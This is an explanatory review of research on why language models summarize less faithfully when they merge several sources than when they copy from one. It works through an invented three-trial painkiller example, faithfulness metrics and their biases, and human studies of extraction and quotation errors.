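# Why language models are less faithful when they combine sources than when they extract from one

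## Extraction, abstraction, synthesis and faithfulness

A text is faithful when it agrees with the sources its writer worked from. Faithfulness is a central concern in research on large language models because people use them to summarize articles, answer questions from search results and compile reports from dozens of papers. A model rarely misstates a passage it copies into its answer, but when it merges several documents into new sentences, it more often produces statements that none of the documents support, or that the documents do not jointly support.

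A small invented case shows what can go wrong. Three trials have tested the same painkiller, and the report of each trial has one sentence of results:

- Trial A: "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%."
- Trial B: "In 80 children, pain did not change."
- Trial C: "In 400 adults, pain fell by 10%."

A model asked what the trials found could quote trial A, "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%", or paraphrase it as "Pain dropped by 30% among 200 adults". Both replies are accurate. It could also reply "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%", which is false of every trial because it combines the 400 adults in trial C with the 30% from trial A. Or it could reply "Trials show the drug works". Trials A and C support this claim, but a reader could not tell from it that the drug did not help the children.

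The quotation is an extraction, which consists of passages copied word for word. The paraphrase is an abstraction, which restates source content in new words and may also drop detail or draw conclusions. Synthesis is output whose statements depend on content from more than one source. Fusion is narrower and merges two or more source sentences into one new sentence. "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" is a fusion with a binding error, which means it attaches a detail that is true of one thing to another.

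### Faithful, true, or both

Most definitions of faithfulness rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) counts a summary as faithful only if the source document entails it. Factuality is agreement with the world, whether or not the source contains the fact. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness from factuality in this way.

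Suppose the report of trial A says that pain fell by 30%, but this is a misprint for 20%. A model that writes "20%", perhaps because it saw the corrected figure in training, is right but unfaithful to the report, while one that copies the misprint is faithful. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted false names and places in Wikipedia texts and had eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, summarize the texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them. The models sometimes restored the true name, larger models more often than small ones, and a simple instruction cut the rate by about half. The paper illustrates the problem with a student's essay that makes Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period, which a model "summarizes" by moving him back to ancient China.

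Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true fact that its source doesn't contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) accepts these additions if they improve the summary, much as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of model errors, counts any fact that the provided text does not entail as a hallucination, even a correct one. The stricter rule is better for comparing extraction with synthesis, because a reader who checks a text against its sources can't inspect what the model remembers from training.

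"Hallucination" here means generated content that the given sources do not support. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic errors, which add material that is not there. In their example, a news article about the London mayoral race mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate, and one model's output describes him as a "former London mayor". The name and the office both come from the article, so the error is intrinsic. Another model adds that the election is in 2016, which is true but counts as extrinsic because the article does not mention it. In the painkiller example, "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" is intrinsic and "Side effects were rare" is extrinsic. Many studies also count entity hallucinations, which are names, numbers, dates or places that are missing from the sources or used for the wrong thing. The misplaced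 30% is also an entity hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues trace intrinsic errors to synthesizing content from the information in the document, and adding sources creates more ways to make such errors. If each trial has one group of patients and one result, a summary of one trial can pair them in only one way. Three trials allow nine pairings, six of them false, and *n* trials allow *n*² − *n* false pairings. This is the number of mistakes possible when a writer merges sources, not an estimate of the error rate, because models do not pair groups and results at random. A writer who copies whole sentences can make none of these mistakes.

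Definitions of these terms have changed, which makes published rates hard to compare. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, redefined intrinsic hallucinations as responses unsupported by the information provided with the request, and extrinsic ones as responses unsupported by the model's training data. Under that scheme, "Side effects were rare" becomes intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

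Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to get past this by requiring every evaluator to declare what counts as the truth (the "reference world model"), how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. A claim can also be "unknown", so "Side effects were rare" doesn't count as a hallucination unless the evaluator treats the trial reports as complete. The rule for conflicts is nearly trivial with a single document, because that document takes precedence. It is harder to set with three trials, because someone has to decide what is true of "the drug" when it helped two groups and did nothing for a third.

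### From extract to free abstraction

Many researchers have measured how abstractive a text is by counting the word sequences it shares with its source. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) objected that such counts miss how the meanings relate. For example, "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" shares every word with its sources but is false. Worledge et al. instead used logical conditions to define five levels of abstractiveness. In the table, *u* is a sentence of the answer and *Q* is the set of source quotations that the sentence cites. ⇒ means "entails", and ⇔ means that each side entails the other.

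| Level | Condition | Example from the three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive output | *u* is the quotation itself | In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%. |
| Quoted generation | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains the quotations word for word | "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%", while "in 80 children, pain did not change". |
| Paraphrased generation | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Pain dropped by 30% among 200 adults and stayed the same among 80 children. |
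| Entailed generation | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Pain fell in both adult trials but not in the trial with children. |
| Abstractive generation | *Q* entails the cited claims in *u*; other claims may have no source | Pain fell in both adult trials but not in children, who break the drug down faster. |

A paraphrase must keep everything that its quotations contain. An entailed sentence may lose information and skip steps of reasoning, as long as it adds nothing. Only the last level allows a claim that doesn't come from the sources, like the remark about how children break down the drug. These conditions describe correct sentences. The false fusion meets none of them, so it falls outside the scale, however close its wording is to the reports.

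Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, offer another classification, based on what a summarizer does to a source passage. Their example source sentence is "Investigators are trying to piece together what led to the deaths". A paraphrase and its source entail each other, as when the summary says that investigators are attempting to figure out how the deaths occurred. A generalization describes the same event in broader terms, such as that investigators are working on a case, so the source entails it but not vice versa. A conclusion is also a one-way entailment, but it states something new that the reader would otherwise have to infer, such as that a mystery surrounds the deaths. Generalizations and conclusions both belong to Worledge and colleagues' entailed level. For trial B, "A group of children had no change in pain" is a generalization, and "The trial in children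 was a disappointment" is a conclusion.

Human summarizers use all three operations, though they mostly paraphrase. Zeweniuk and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator compared one summary passage with one source passage at a time, so a statement that needs several source passages together could be labeled "not aligned".

### Checking a copy and checking a synthesis

A program can check a quotation without interpreting it, by searching the source for the same string of characters. Worledge and colleagues located the sources of their quoted sentences this way.

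Matching a quotation to its source does not show that the context supports it. In their study, one answer to a question about Indian constitutional law quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The cited web page did contain those words, but as one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that readers had to judge true or false. Copied sentences can also mislead when they are placed next to different sentences, as *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) documents. If the report of trial C went on "They also slept better", and a summary placed that sentence straight after the one about the children, readers would attribute the better sleep to the wrong patients.

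The sentence "The larger of the two adult trials had the smaller effect" is correct, but no single report contains or entails it, because the reader has to compare the sizes and results of trials A and C. A checker who does not know which sources a sentence rests on must look for a set of sources that together entail it. There are 7 possible sets for three sources, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Worledge and colleagues propose breaking the sentence into smaller claims, each with its own source, but concede that the claims that matter may be implicit. They are implicit in this example, because the sentence depends on the trial sizes, 200 and 400, without stating them.

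*Which Information Matters?* (2024) classifies information in a summary as redundant (every source has it), unique (one source has it) or synergistic (it arises only when a reader considers the sources together). The finding that the children's pain did not change is unique to trial B, while the comparison of the two adult trials is synergistic.

Tools that match each statement to a single source passage work poorly on synergistic statements, which follow only from several pieces of evidence together. *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?* (Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues, 2022) used a program that pairs each proposition in a summary with a proposition in a source. The program worked well on news but gave unreliable results on summaries of medical studies, partly because of abbreviations and partly because many statements, such as one that the studies disagree, were synergistic.

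The standard tests for checkers seldom require combining several points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on examples from nine datasets and sorted 24,100 of the results by strategy. The main strategy was finding and matching a single passage. Combining several points was much rarer, although about half of the cases in one news dataset required it. They kept only the examples where the model had reached the official answer, which removed about a fifth of the material. The removed examples were quite possibly the harder ones, so the datasets may require somewhat more combining than they found.

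### Unsupported and unrepresentative

A synthesis can fail because it includes an unsupported sentence, such as "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%." A careful reader who checks the three reports will catch the error.

A summary can also be unfaithful when every sentence in it has support. Suppose a summary reads, "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%. In 400 adults, pain fell by 10%." Both sentences are exact copies and pass the string match, but a parent who read them would get the wrong idea. The summary is unrepresentative, meaning that each statement is supported but together they misrepresent the sources. Extraction doesn't prevent this, because the choice of sentences alone can cause it. People also mislead one another this way, and *JANUS* (2026), a test of slanted communication by language models, builds on older research into paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

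To judge whether a summary is representative, one needs an idea of the sources' aggregate, meaning what they show on balance. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, treat it as a weighted mean. If *z*ⱼ is the result of source *j* and αⱼ its weight, the aggregate of *n* sources is (1/*n*) Σ αⱼ*z*ⱼ. With equal weights, the three trials average (30 + 0 + 10) / 3, a fall in pain of about 13%. Weighting each trial by its number of patients gives (200 × 30 + 80 × 0 + 400 × 10) / 680, or about 15%. Neither figure is the result for any group that took part, and a summary that reported only the mean would also hide the children's result. DeYoung and colleagues allow for this in their example of film reviews, where a summary of mixed reviews should convey that the critics disagreed.

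They also ask that a summary be sensitive to its inputs, so that it changes when the mix of evidence changes. "Trials show the drug works" does badly by this standard because it could stay the same if trial B were removed.

That sentence may also be unsupported, depending on how one reads it. Trials A and C entail it if it means that some trials found a benefit, but trial B is evidence against it if it means that the drug works for patients in general. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous when two reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness, and they want evaluators to set such cases aside before scoring.

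A model can overstate its evidence through wording alone, without combining sources. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) lists three ways in which a summary of research can claim more than the original. It can drop the quantity, so that "200 adults" becomes "patients", change the past tense to the present, so that "pain fell" becomes "the drug relieves pain", or turn a finding into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe it". Summaries of single abstracts by six of the ten models tested, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain conclusions of these kinds.

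### Rewording and merging are separate steps

Rewording and merging often occur together, so it is easy to blame one for errors caused by the other. The painkiller sentences show that each can happen alone. "Pain dropped by 30% among 200 adults" only rewords trial A. "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" merges two trials by copying its first half word for word from trial C and its second half from trial A. "Pain fell in both adult trials but not in the trial with children" correctly rewords and merges the trials.

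Linguists distinguished these steps long before large language models. A 2002 study by Jing of how people write summaries, which Zeweniuk and colleagues take as their closest forerunner, listed combining sentences and paraphrasing words as two of six operations. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish compression, which shortens or rephrases one sentence, from fusion, which draws on two or more. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) describes two forms of fusion. A writer can merge passages with similar content and cut the repetition, as in "pain fell in both adult trials", or join different content with a connecting word, as in "but not in the trial with children". In the second form, the "but" is itself a claim that needs checking.

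Experiments can easily confound the effects of rewording and combining sources. In the systems that Worledge and colleagues built, the more abstractive sentences also tended to draw on more quotations, so either could explain a drop in quality from one level to the next. A task that appears to require merging may also need very little of it. Wolhandler and colleagues examined nine sets of four news articles, each set with a summary written by a person, and found that a single article covered 70% of the propositions in the summary and two articles covered 95%. A model could therefore have produced most of the summary's content by rewording one well-chosen article. Adding documents also lengthens the input, and a correct sentence can still cite the wrong report, but neither problem is a failure to combine sources. To isolate the effect of merging, an experimenter has to add sources while keeping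 the wording and the length of the input as steady as possible.

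## How faithfulness is measured, and why several sources make it harder

Any experiment on synthesis needs a way to count unfaithful statements. Human judgment is the standard, but it is slow and expensive to collect, so most large comparisons use a program that scores a text against its source. Researchers have built four main kinds of program, mostly for texts with a single source. Each kind handles a sentence like "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" differently.

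### Counting names and numbers

The simplest check looks for names that are missing from the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, count the people, places, organizations and other named entities in a summary. If *N*(*h*) is the number of entities in summary *h*, and *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) is the number that also occur in source *s*, then

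precision = *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) / *N*(*h*)

In one of their examples, a summary compares coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK. The article never mentions the UK, so the summary scores 2/3.

The published version skips numbers and dates because writers express them in too many ways, so it has nothing to score in the painkiller sentence. If it counted numbers, the false sentence would get a perfect score of 2/2, since both of its numbers occur in the reports. Nan and colleagues say that wrong relations between entities from the source are much harder to identify than invented entities, and they leave them to later work. Adding sources makes these errors easier to miss, because each document adds names and numbers that a wrong sentence can match.

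Matching names works better when the experimenter has planted the errors. Li and colleagues put false names into Wikipedia texts, so they knew both the planted name and the original and could look for each in a model's output.

### Testing for entailment

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another. Early classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences and did badly on whole articles. In one test they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

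*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial errors. A program made these errors by negating a correct sentence, changing a pronoun, or replacing a name or number with another from the same article. Replacing 200 with 400 in "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%" gives the false painkiller sentence, so FactCC was trained on this kind of error, at least within one article. It reached a weighted accuracy of 72.88%, about 20 points above an ordinary entailment classifier. But it fails on highly abstractive summaries, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

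Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, kept the ordinary classifiers and cut the texts into pieces that suited them. Their method compares every source sentence *i* with every summary sentence *j*, which gives a grid of entailment probabilities *E*ᵢⱼ. Each summary sentence keeps its best score, and the summary gets the mean of these over its *N* sentences:

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

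In the paper's worked example, three summary sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67, their average. The 0.04 correctly marks an unsupported sentence. Given the whole document and the whole summary at once, the same classifier produced an entailment probability of 0.91. A second version of the method, which learns from all the scores rather than only the best one, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% against human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so random guessing gets 50%.

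No trial report entails "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%", so a perfect classifier would catch the error. Real classifiers make mistakes, and Laban and colleagues warn that taking the best score is very sensitive to outliers. The risk of a false match grows with the amount of source text. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds entailment in 1% of sentence pairs, and its mistakes are independent. An unsupported statement then has about a 40% chance of a false match in a 50-sentence article, and about a 78% chance across three such articles. Mistakes probably cluster in practice, which would make the increase smaller.

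### Asking questions

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) checks a summary by turning it into questions about the source. It hides a phrase in the summary, and one model writes a question that the phrase answers. A second model then answers the question from the source. The more words this answer shares with the hidden phrase, the higher the score.

If the program hides "30%", the question might be "By how much did pain fall in 400 adults?" The answer in the reports is 10%, which exposes the error. If it hides "400 adults", the question might be "In whom did pain fall by 30%?" The answer, "200 adults", earns half credit for the word "adults". The result also depends heavily on how the question is worded. If trial C were the only source, "By how much did pain fall?" would still expose the error, because the answer could only be 10%. With three reports, the second model might pick trial A's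 30%, and the false sentence would pass.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that the results of question-answering metrics depend heavily on how a system writes its questions and how well it detects questions that the source doesn't answer. By choosing these components carefully, the researchers improved on earlier question-answering metrics by 14% on average and beat the best entailment metric. Combining the two kinds of metric worked better still. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) notes that question answering suits information stated directly in the text and works less well for abstractive reasoning.

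Some metrics instead generate questions from the source and look for the answers in the summary, which tests coverage. The question "What happened to pain in 80 children?" has no answer in the summary "Trials show the drug works", so a metric of this type could detect an omission that the others would miss.

### Checking claim by claim

More recent checkers are language models that read a document and a claim and decide whether the document supports it. Some are general models with a suitable prompt, and others are small models trained for the job, such as the one in *MiniCheck* (2024). If *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*) is 1 when document *D*ⱼ supports sentence *c* and 0 when it does not, then the verdict on the sentence is

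verdict(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

A sentence passes if at least one document supports it on its own. For part of its training data, MiniCheck used documents that GPT-4 had written so that each fact followed only from two sentences together. GPT-4 then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, which usually left the fact unsupported. The small model learned from this to combine evidence, but only within one document.

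Many checkers first split a sentence into "atomic facts". In one example from *MiniCheck*, a summary of an interview says that airlines blame weather and labor problems, "but experts disagree". The sentence contains four facts, one of which is false because the expert conceded the point about the weather. Splitting requires many calls to the checker. A biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. Splitting also adds little accuracy. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it with ten checkers, including GPT-5.2, and no score moved by more than half a point.

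When there are several sources, splitting a sentence into facts and checking each one separately can miss an error. "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" might become "A trial had 400 adults" and "Pain fell by 30% in a trial". If trial C supports the first fact and trial A supports the second, both pass, even though the original sentence is false. A splitter could avoid this by keeping the number of patients attached to the result, but that would leave the sentence unsplit.

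### True statements that need two documents

"The larger of the two adult trials had the smaller effect" is true, but neither trial A nor trial C supports it alone. A checker that reads one report at a time scores the claim 0 against each of the three trials, so taking the highest score also gives 0. *MiniCheck* explicitly makes the assumption behind this method, that each supported claim can be validated by a single document. It keeps the assumption for all ten of its datasets because none of them requires a checker to combine evidence from separate documents.

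Splitting a sentence into separate facts lets a method accept some true statements it would otherwise reject. "Pain fell in trials A and C" splits into two facts, each supported by its own report. The comparison of the two trials can't be split this way. The table shows how each method would judge the two sentences, on the generous assumption that every model involved works perfectly.

| Check | "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" (false) | "The larger of the two adult trials had the smaller effect" (true) |
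|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Passes, 2/2 | No score, nothing to match |
| Entailment by the best single source sentence | Fails | Fails |
| Question answering | Fails or passes, depending on the questions | Fails, no report contains the answer |
| Whole sentence against one report at a time | Fails | Fails |
| Separate facts against one report at a time | Can pass | Fails |
| Whole sentence against all reports together | Fails | Passes |

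Only the last method gets both sentences right. *MiniCheck* mentions it as a simple extension, which joins the documents and checks the claim against the combined text. The checker then has to find the relevant passages in a longer text and combine them correctly, the same task the writer may have got wrong. Older classifiers had little training for this. *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020) used FactCC only on summaries of single documents, because nobody had trained a version on multi-document data.

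### Agreement with human labels

In 2024 the best checkers were right about three times in four. On the ten human-labelled datasets in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, and the best small model got 74.7% at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The simpler version of Laban and colleagues' method got 67.9% and QAFactEval 66.5%. On the dataset of answers to expert-written questions, no checker did better than 60%.

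*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the detectors used by popular leaderboards score below 80% on standard datasets. Bao and colleagues then built a harder test from 660 summaries, produced by having ten models each summarize the same 66 passages. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and several were close to 50%. These figures understate how well detectors do in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries the detectors had disagreed about. The passages are short, half of them between 106 and 380 words, so the poor results are not due to long or multiple sources.

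The human annotators also had trouble agreeing. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, some batches scored 0 before the annotators discussed their labels. After discussion, agreement on whether a summary contained a clear and unwanted hallucination was 0.68. The reliability of these labels limits how well a detector can score when it is tested against them.

Checkers improved a good deal in 2025. Si and colleagues tested them on 12 datasets and measured macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms for both labels. GPT-4o scored 76.1, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and their own model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 86.4. These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, because Si and colleagues used a different measure and a cleaned version of the data, after other researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabeled.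 But GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were tested on the same data, so the ten-point difference between them reflects better checking.

One of the 12 datasets, HoVer, has claims that take several steps of reasoning to verify. GPT-5.2 and the small model both scored 82.9 on it, a little below their averages. A newer MiniCheck model scored 74.9, well below its average of 80.7. OpenAI's o1 did better on HoVer than on the other datasets, but the other three results suggest that a checker's average can overstate its ability on claims that combine evidence.

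*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, detect errors in the logs of AI agents. These logs record an agent's plans, its use of tools and what the tools returned. Half of them contained planted errors, such as a step that distorts a tool's result. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with about 84% on encyclopedia-style texts with planted factual errors. A model can often spot a wrong fact from what it learned in training, but to find an error in a log it has to compare the steps with one another, which is closer to checking a synthesis. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the exact percentages may not apply to agents' real mistakes.

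### Single-document leaderboards

The best-known public rankings of faithfulness test models on one document at a time. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, asks each model to summarize an article. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores the summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The current test has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which lists May 2026 as the last update.

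Newer and larger models do not always hallucinate less. AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports a hallucination rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reports 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These rates measure how often one detector flags a summary of one article. They don't measure whether a model given several reports matches the right result to the right trial, or whether it identifies disagreements between the reports. They also don't explain why Flash-Lite does so well. It may invent less, or it may stay closer to the article's wording, which makes a detector less likely to flag the summary. For the same reason, a model that only copied an article's opening sentences would do very well.

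The ranking also depends on what counts as an error. In Bao and colleagues' hard cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clear and unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when doubtful cases and harmless additions, such as correct background knowledge, were included.

Vectara has since tried to improve its detection. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language model that judges outputs using examples of hallucinations that people have marked. It covers question answering and writing from data as well as summaries.

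### Do the metrics favor copying?

If detectors find copied sentences easier to approve, some of the measured advantage of extraction could come from the detectors. Suppose a share *r* of statements is unfaithful, and a detector flags a share *s* of those and, by mistake, a share *f* of the faithful ones. The measured error rate is then

measured rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

A detector's mistakes can make synthesized statements look much less faithful than copied ones when there is no real difference. In a hypothetical example, 5% of the statements in each set are unfaithful. The detector catches 80% of the errors in both sets, but it wrongly flags 1% of the faithful copies and 15% of the faithful syntheses. The measured rates of unfaithfulness are then about 5% for the copied statements and 18% for the synthesized ones.

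Training data may explain why some detectors behave like this. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) reports that FactCC's training examples of consistent text were copied or paraphrased source sentences. The examples therefore included no correct statements that combined several sentences. Laban and colleagues trained the second version of their method on the same data. Durmus and colleagues found that several metrics, including word overlap and entailment models, agreed much less with human judgments on highly abstractive summaries.

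The bias is weaker in other kinds of checker. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that entailment metrics handle changed wording better than metrics that match words, including those based on question answering. MiniCheck's training data included correct claims that needed several sentences to support them. Malin and colleagues found that language models used as judges usually agree with people more closely than other metrics do. Even these checkers will reject true syntheses if they read one document at a time.

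Other metrics have the opposite bias. A metric that counts names and numbers misses every binding error made from the sources' own words, so *s* is zero for those errors and synthesis looks safer than it is. An automatic score can therefore exaggerate or hide the gap, depending on the metric and the kind of error.

Human readers find a gap too, so the metrics can't have created all of it. Durmus and colleagues left out sentences copied straight from the source and asked people to judge the rest. Readers judged sentences from one summarizer, BertSum, faithful 95% of the time when it was trained on a dataset of fairly extractive summaries, and 61% of the time when it was trained on XSum, which has very abstractive one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Readers also agreed with one another less on the XSum sentences, so those judgments were noisier.

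The training data probably explains part of the difference. An XSum summary is the article's first sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the article, so it often contains names that are not in the remaining text. Nan and colleagues found that only 79% of the names in these human-written summaries appeared in the article, against about 97% in the more extractive dataset. A model that imitates these summaries learns to add names that are not in the article. When Nan and colleagues removed the training examples whose summaries contained such names, the share of names in a model's summaries that appeared in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, although the summaries it learned from were still highly abstractive.

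## Errors that human readers find in extracted and in merged sentences

Readers find few false statements in summaries made entirely of copied sentences, but they find a good deal that is confusing or misleading. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, four annotators spent about three months on 1,600 such summaries, which 16 extractive systems had made from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two annotators read each summary, and they found at least one problem in 484 (30.3%).

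| Problem | Share of summaries | What goes wrong | Does the article entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coreference | 15.4% | A word such as "he" or "this" has nothing clear to refer to | Usually |
| Incomplete discourse | 10.7% | A word such as "but" has lost the sentence it connects to | Usually |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% | The choice of sentences leaves a wrong impression | Usually |
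| Incorrect coreference | 3.9% | A word such as "that" now refers to something else | No |
| Incorrect discourse | 1.1% | Two passages join into a connection the article doesn't make | No |

One of the articles reports that most climbers who try to reach the top of Mount Everest fail but leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. The next paragraph begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team that plans to collect some of it. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbers and the army team but omitted the part about the trash, so the failures appear to be the reason for the expedition. Another system, which copies parts of sentences, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

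Copying a whole sentence can't introduce a wrong name or number into it, so the errors are in how the copied sentences relate to each other without their original context. Copying protects less against errors as the copied pieces get smaller. The system with the most cases of incorrect discourse copied parts of sentences rather than whole ones.

Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse are failures of entailment. They affected 63 and 18 of the 1,600 summaries, so at most 81, or about 5%, had either error. A 2018 study cited in *Extractive is not Faithful* found that about 30% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same dataset were not entailed by their source. FRANK, a 2021 annotation study, found that about 42% of abstractive summaries were unfaithful, counting errors of coreference, discourse and grammar as well as wrong names and verbs. The comparison is rough because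 the annotators and systems differed from study to study. But on entailment alone, the gap between 5% and 30% is much wider than one would expect from the headline figure of 30.3%.

The safest extractive system took the first three sentences of each article, which kept neighboring sentences together. The two worst were "oracles", which use a human-written summary to pick the passages that best match its words, often from the middle of the article. A summary of several documents can't be one unbroken passage, so it has more places where copied sentences are joined without their original context. The study didn't measure this case, because every summary came from one article and kept the original order.

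Automatic checkers mostly miss these faults. FactCC's correlation with the human labels was 0.11, and that of QuestEval, a question-answering metric, was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If readers object to misleading statements as well as false ones, a comparison that relied on such metrics would therefore overstate how faithful extraction is.

### When models misquote

The systems in that study copied text by program, so their quotations were exact. A language model writes a quotation word by word and may change it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow each clinical claim with a short word-for-word quotation. A program then searched the cited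 section for the quotation, ignoring differences such as capitalization and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.

For 11 of the models, between 94.5% and 100% of quotations passed, with Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reaching 100%. Three small models did much worse: GLM-4.7 Flash (78.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2%). Most current models can evidently copy a short passage they are given.

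The quotations often did not fully support the sentences that the models wrote around them. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The guideline sentence it quoted gives the dose but not the starting week.

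The 37.1% understates the share of claims that are true to the guidelines. When a judge model searched everything Opus 5 had read, it found support for many of the remaining claims, which brought the total to 85.1%. Across all 14 models, the quotation contradicted the claim in only 2 of 7,049 cases. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, it was usually because the quotation lacked a detail. The models copied quotations accurately, but in about 6% of the quoted claims, the model's own sentence made a recommendation stronger than the quotation did or widened the group of patients.

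Consumer chatbots misquoted more often in a 2025 study of news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organizations evaluate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. These are shares of answers, which may each contain several quotations, whereas an earlier BBC study counted individual quotations. In answers from December 2024, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article, as Nieman Lab reported.

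The errors took several forms. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had denounced a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets wrote that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who checked the answer suspected that the phrase came from them. ChatGPT also credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The quoted words were accurate, but the cited article made clear that his economy minister had said them. A program that only searched the article for the quotation would have missed this binding error.

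The 2026 results look far better than the 2025 ones, partly because the models are newer and partly because the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the relevant sections and told them to copy, while the news assistants had to find their own articles and weren't asked for exact quotations.

A system that only copies passages can still choose the wrong ones. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers only by showing passages from them. They compared its choices with passages that language researchers had marked as relevant, using a word-level F1 score, which is 100 if the system and the researchers mark exactly the same words and falls when the system marks too much or too little. A small model trained for the task scored 53.6, and the best general language model scored 48.7. Some of the mismatch may be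 reasonable disagreement about where a relevant passage begins and ends. In the remaining cases, readers get accurately copied sentences that don't answer the question, or miss ones that do.

### When summarizers merge sentences

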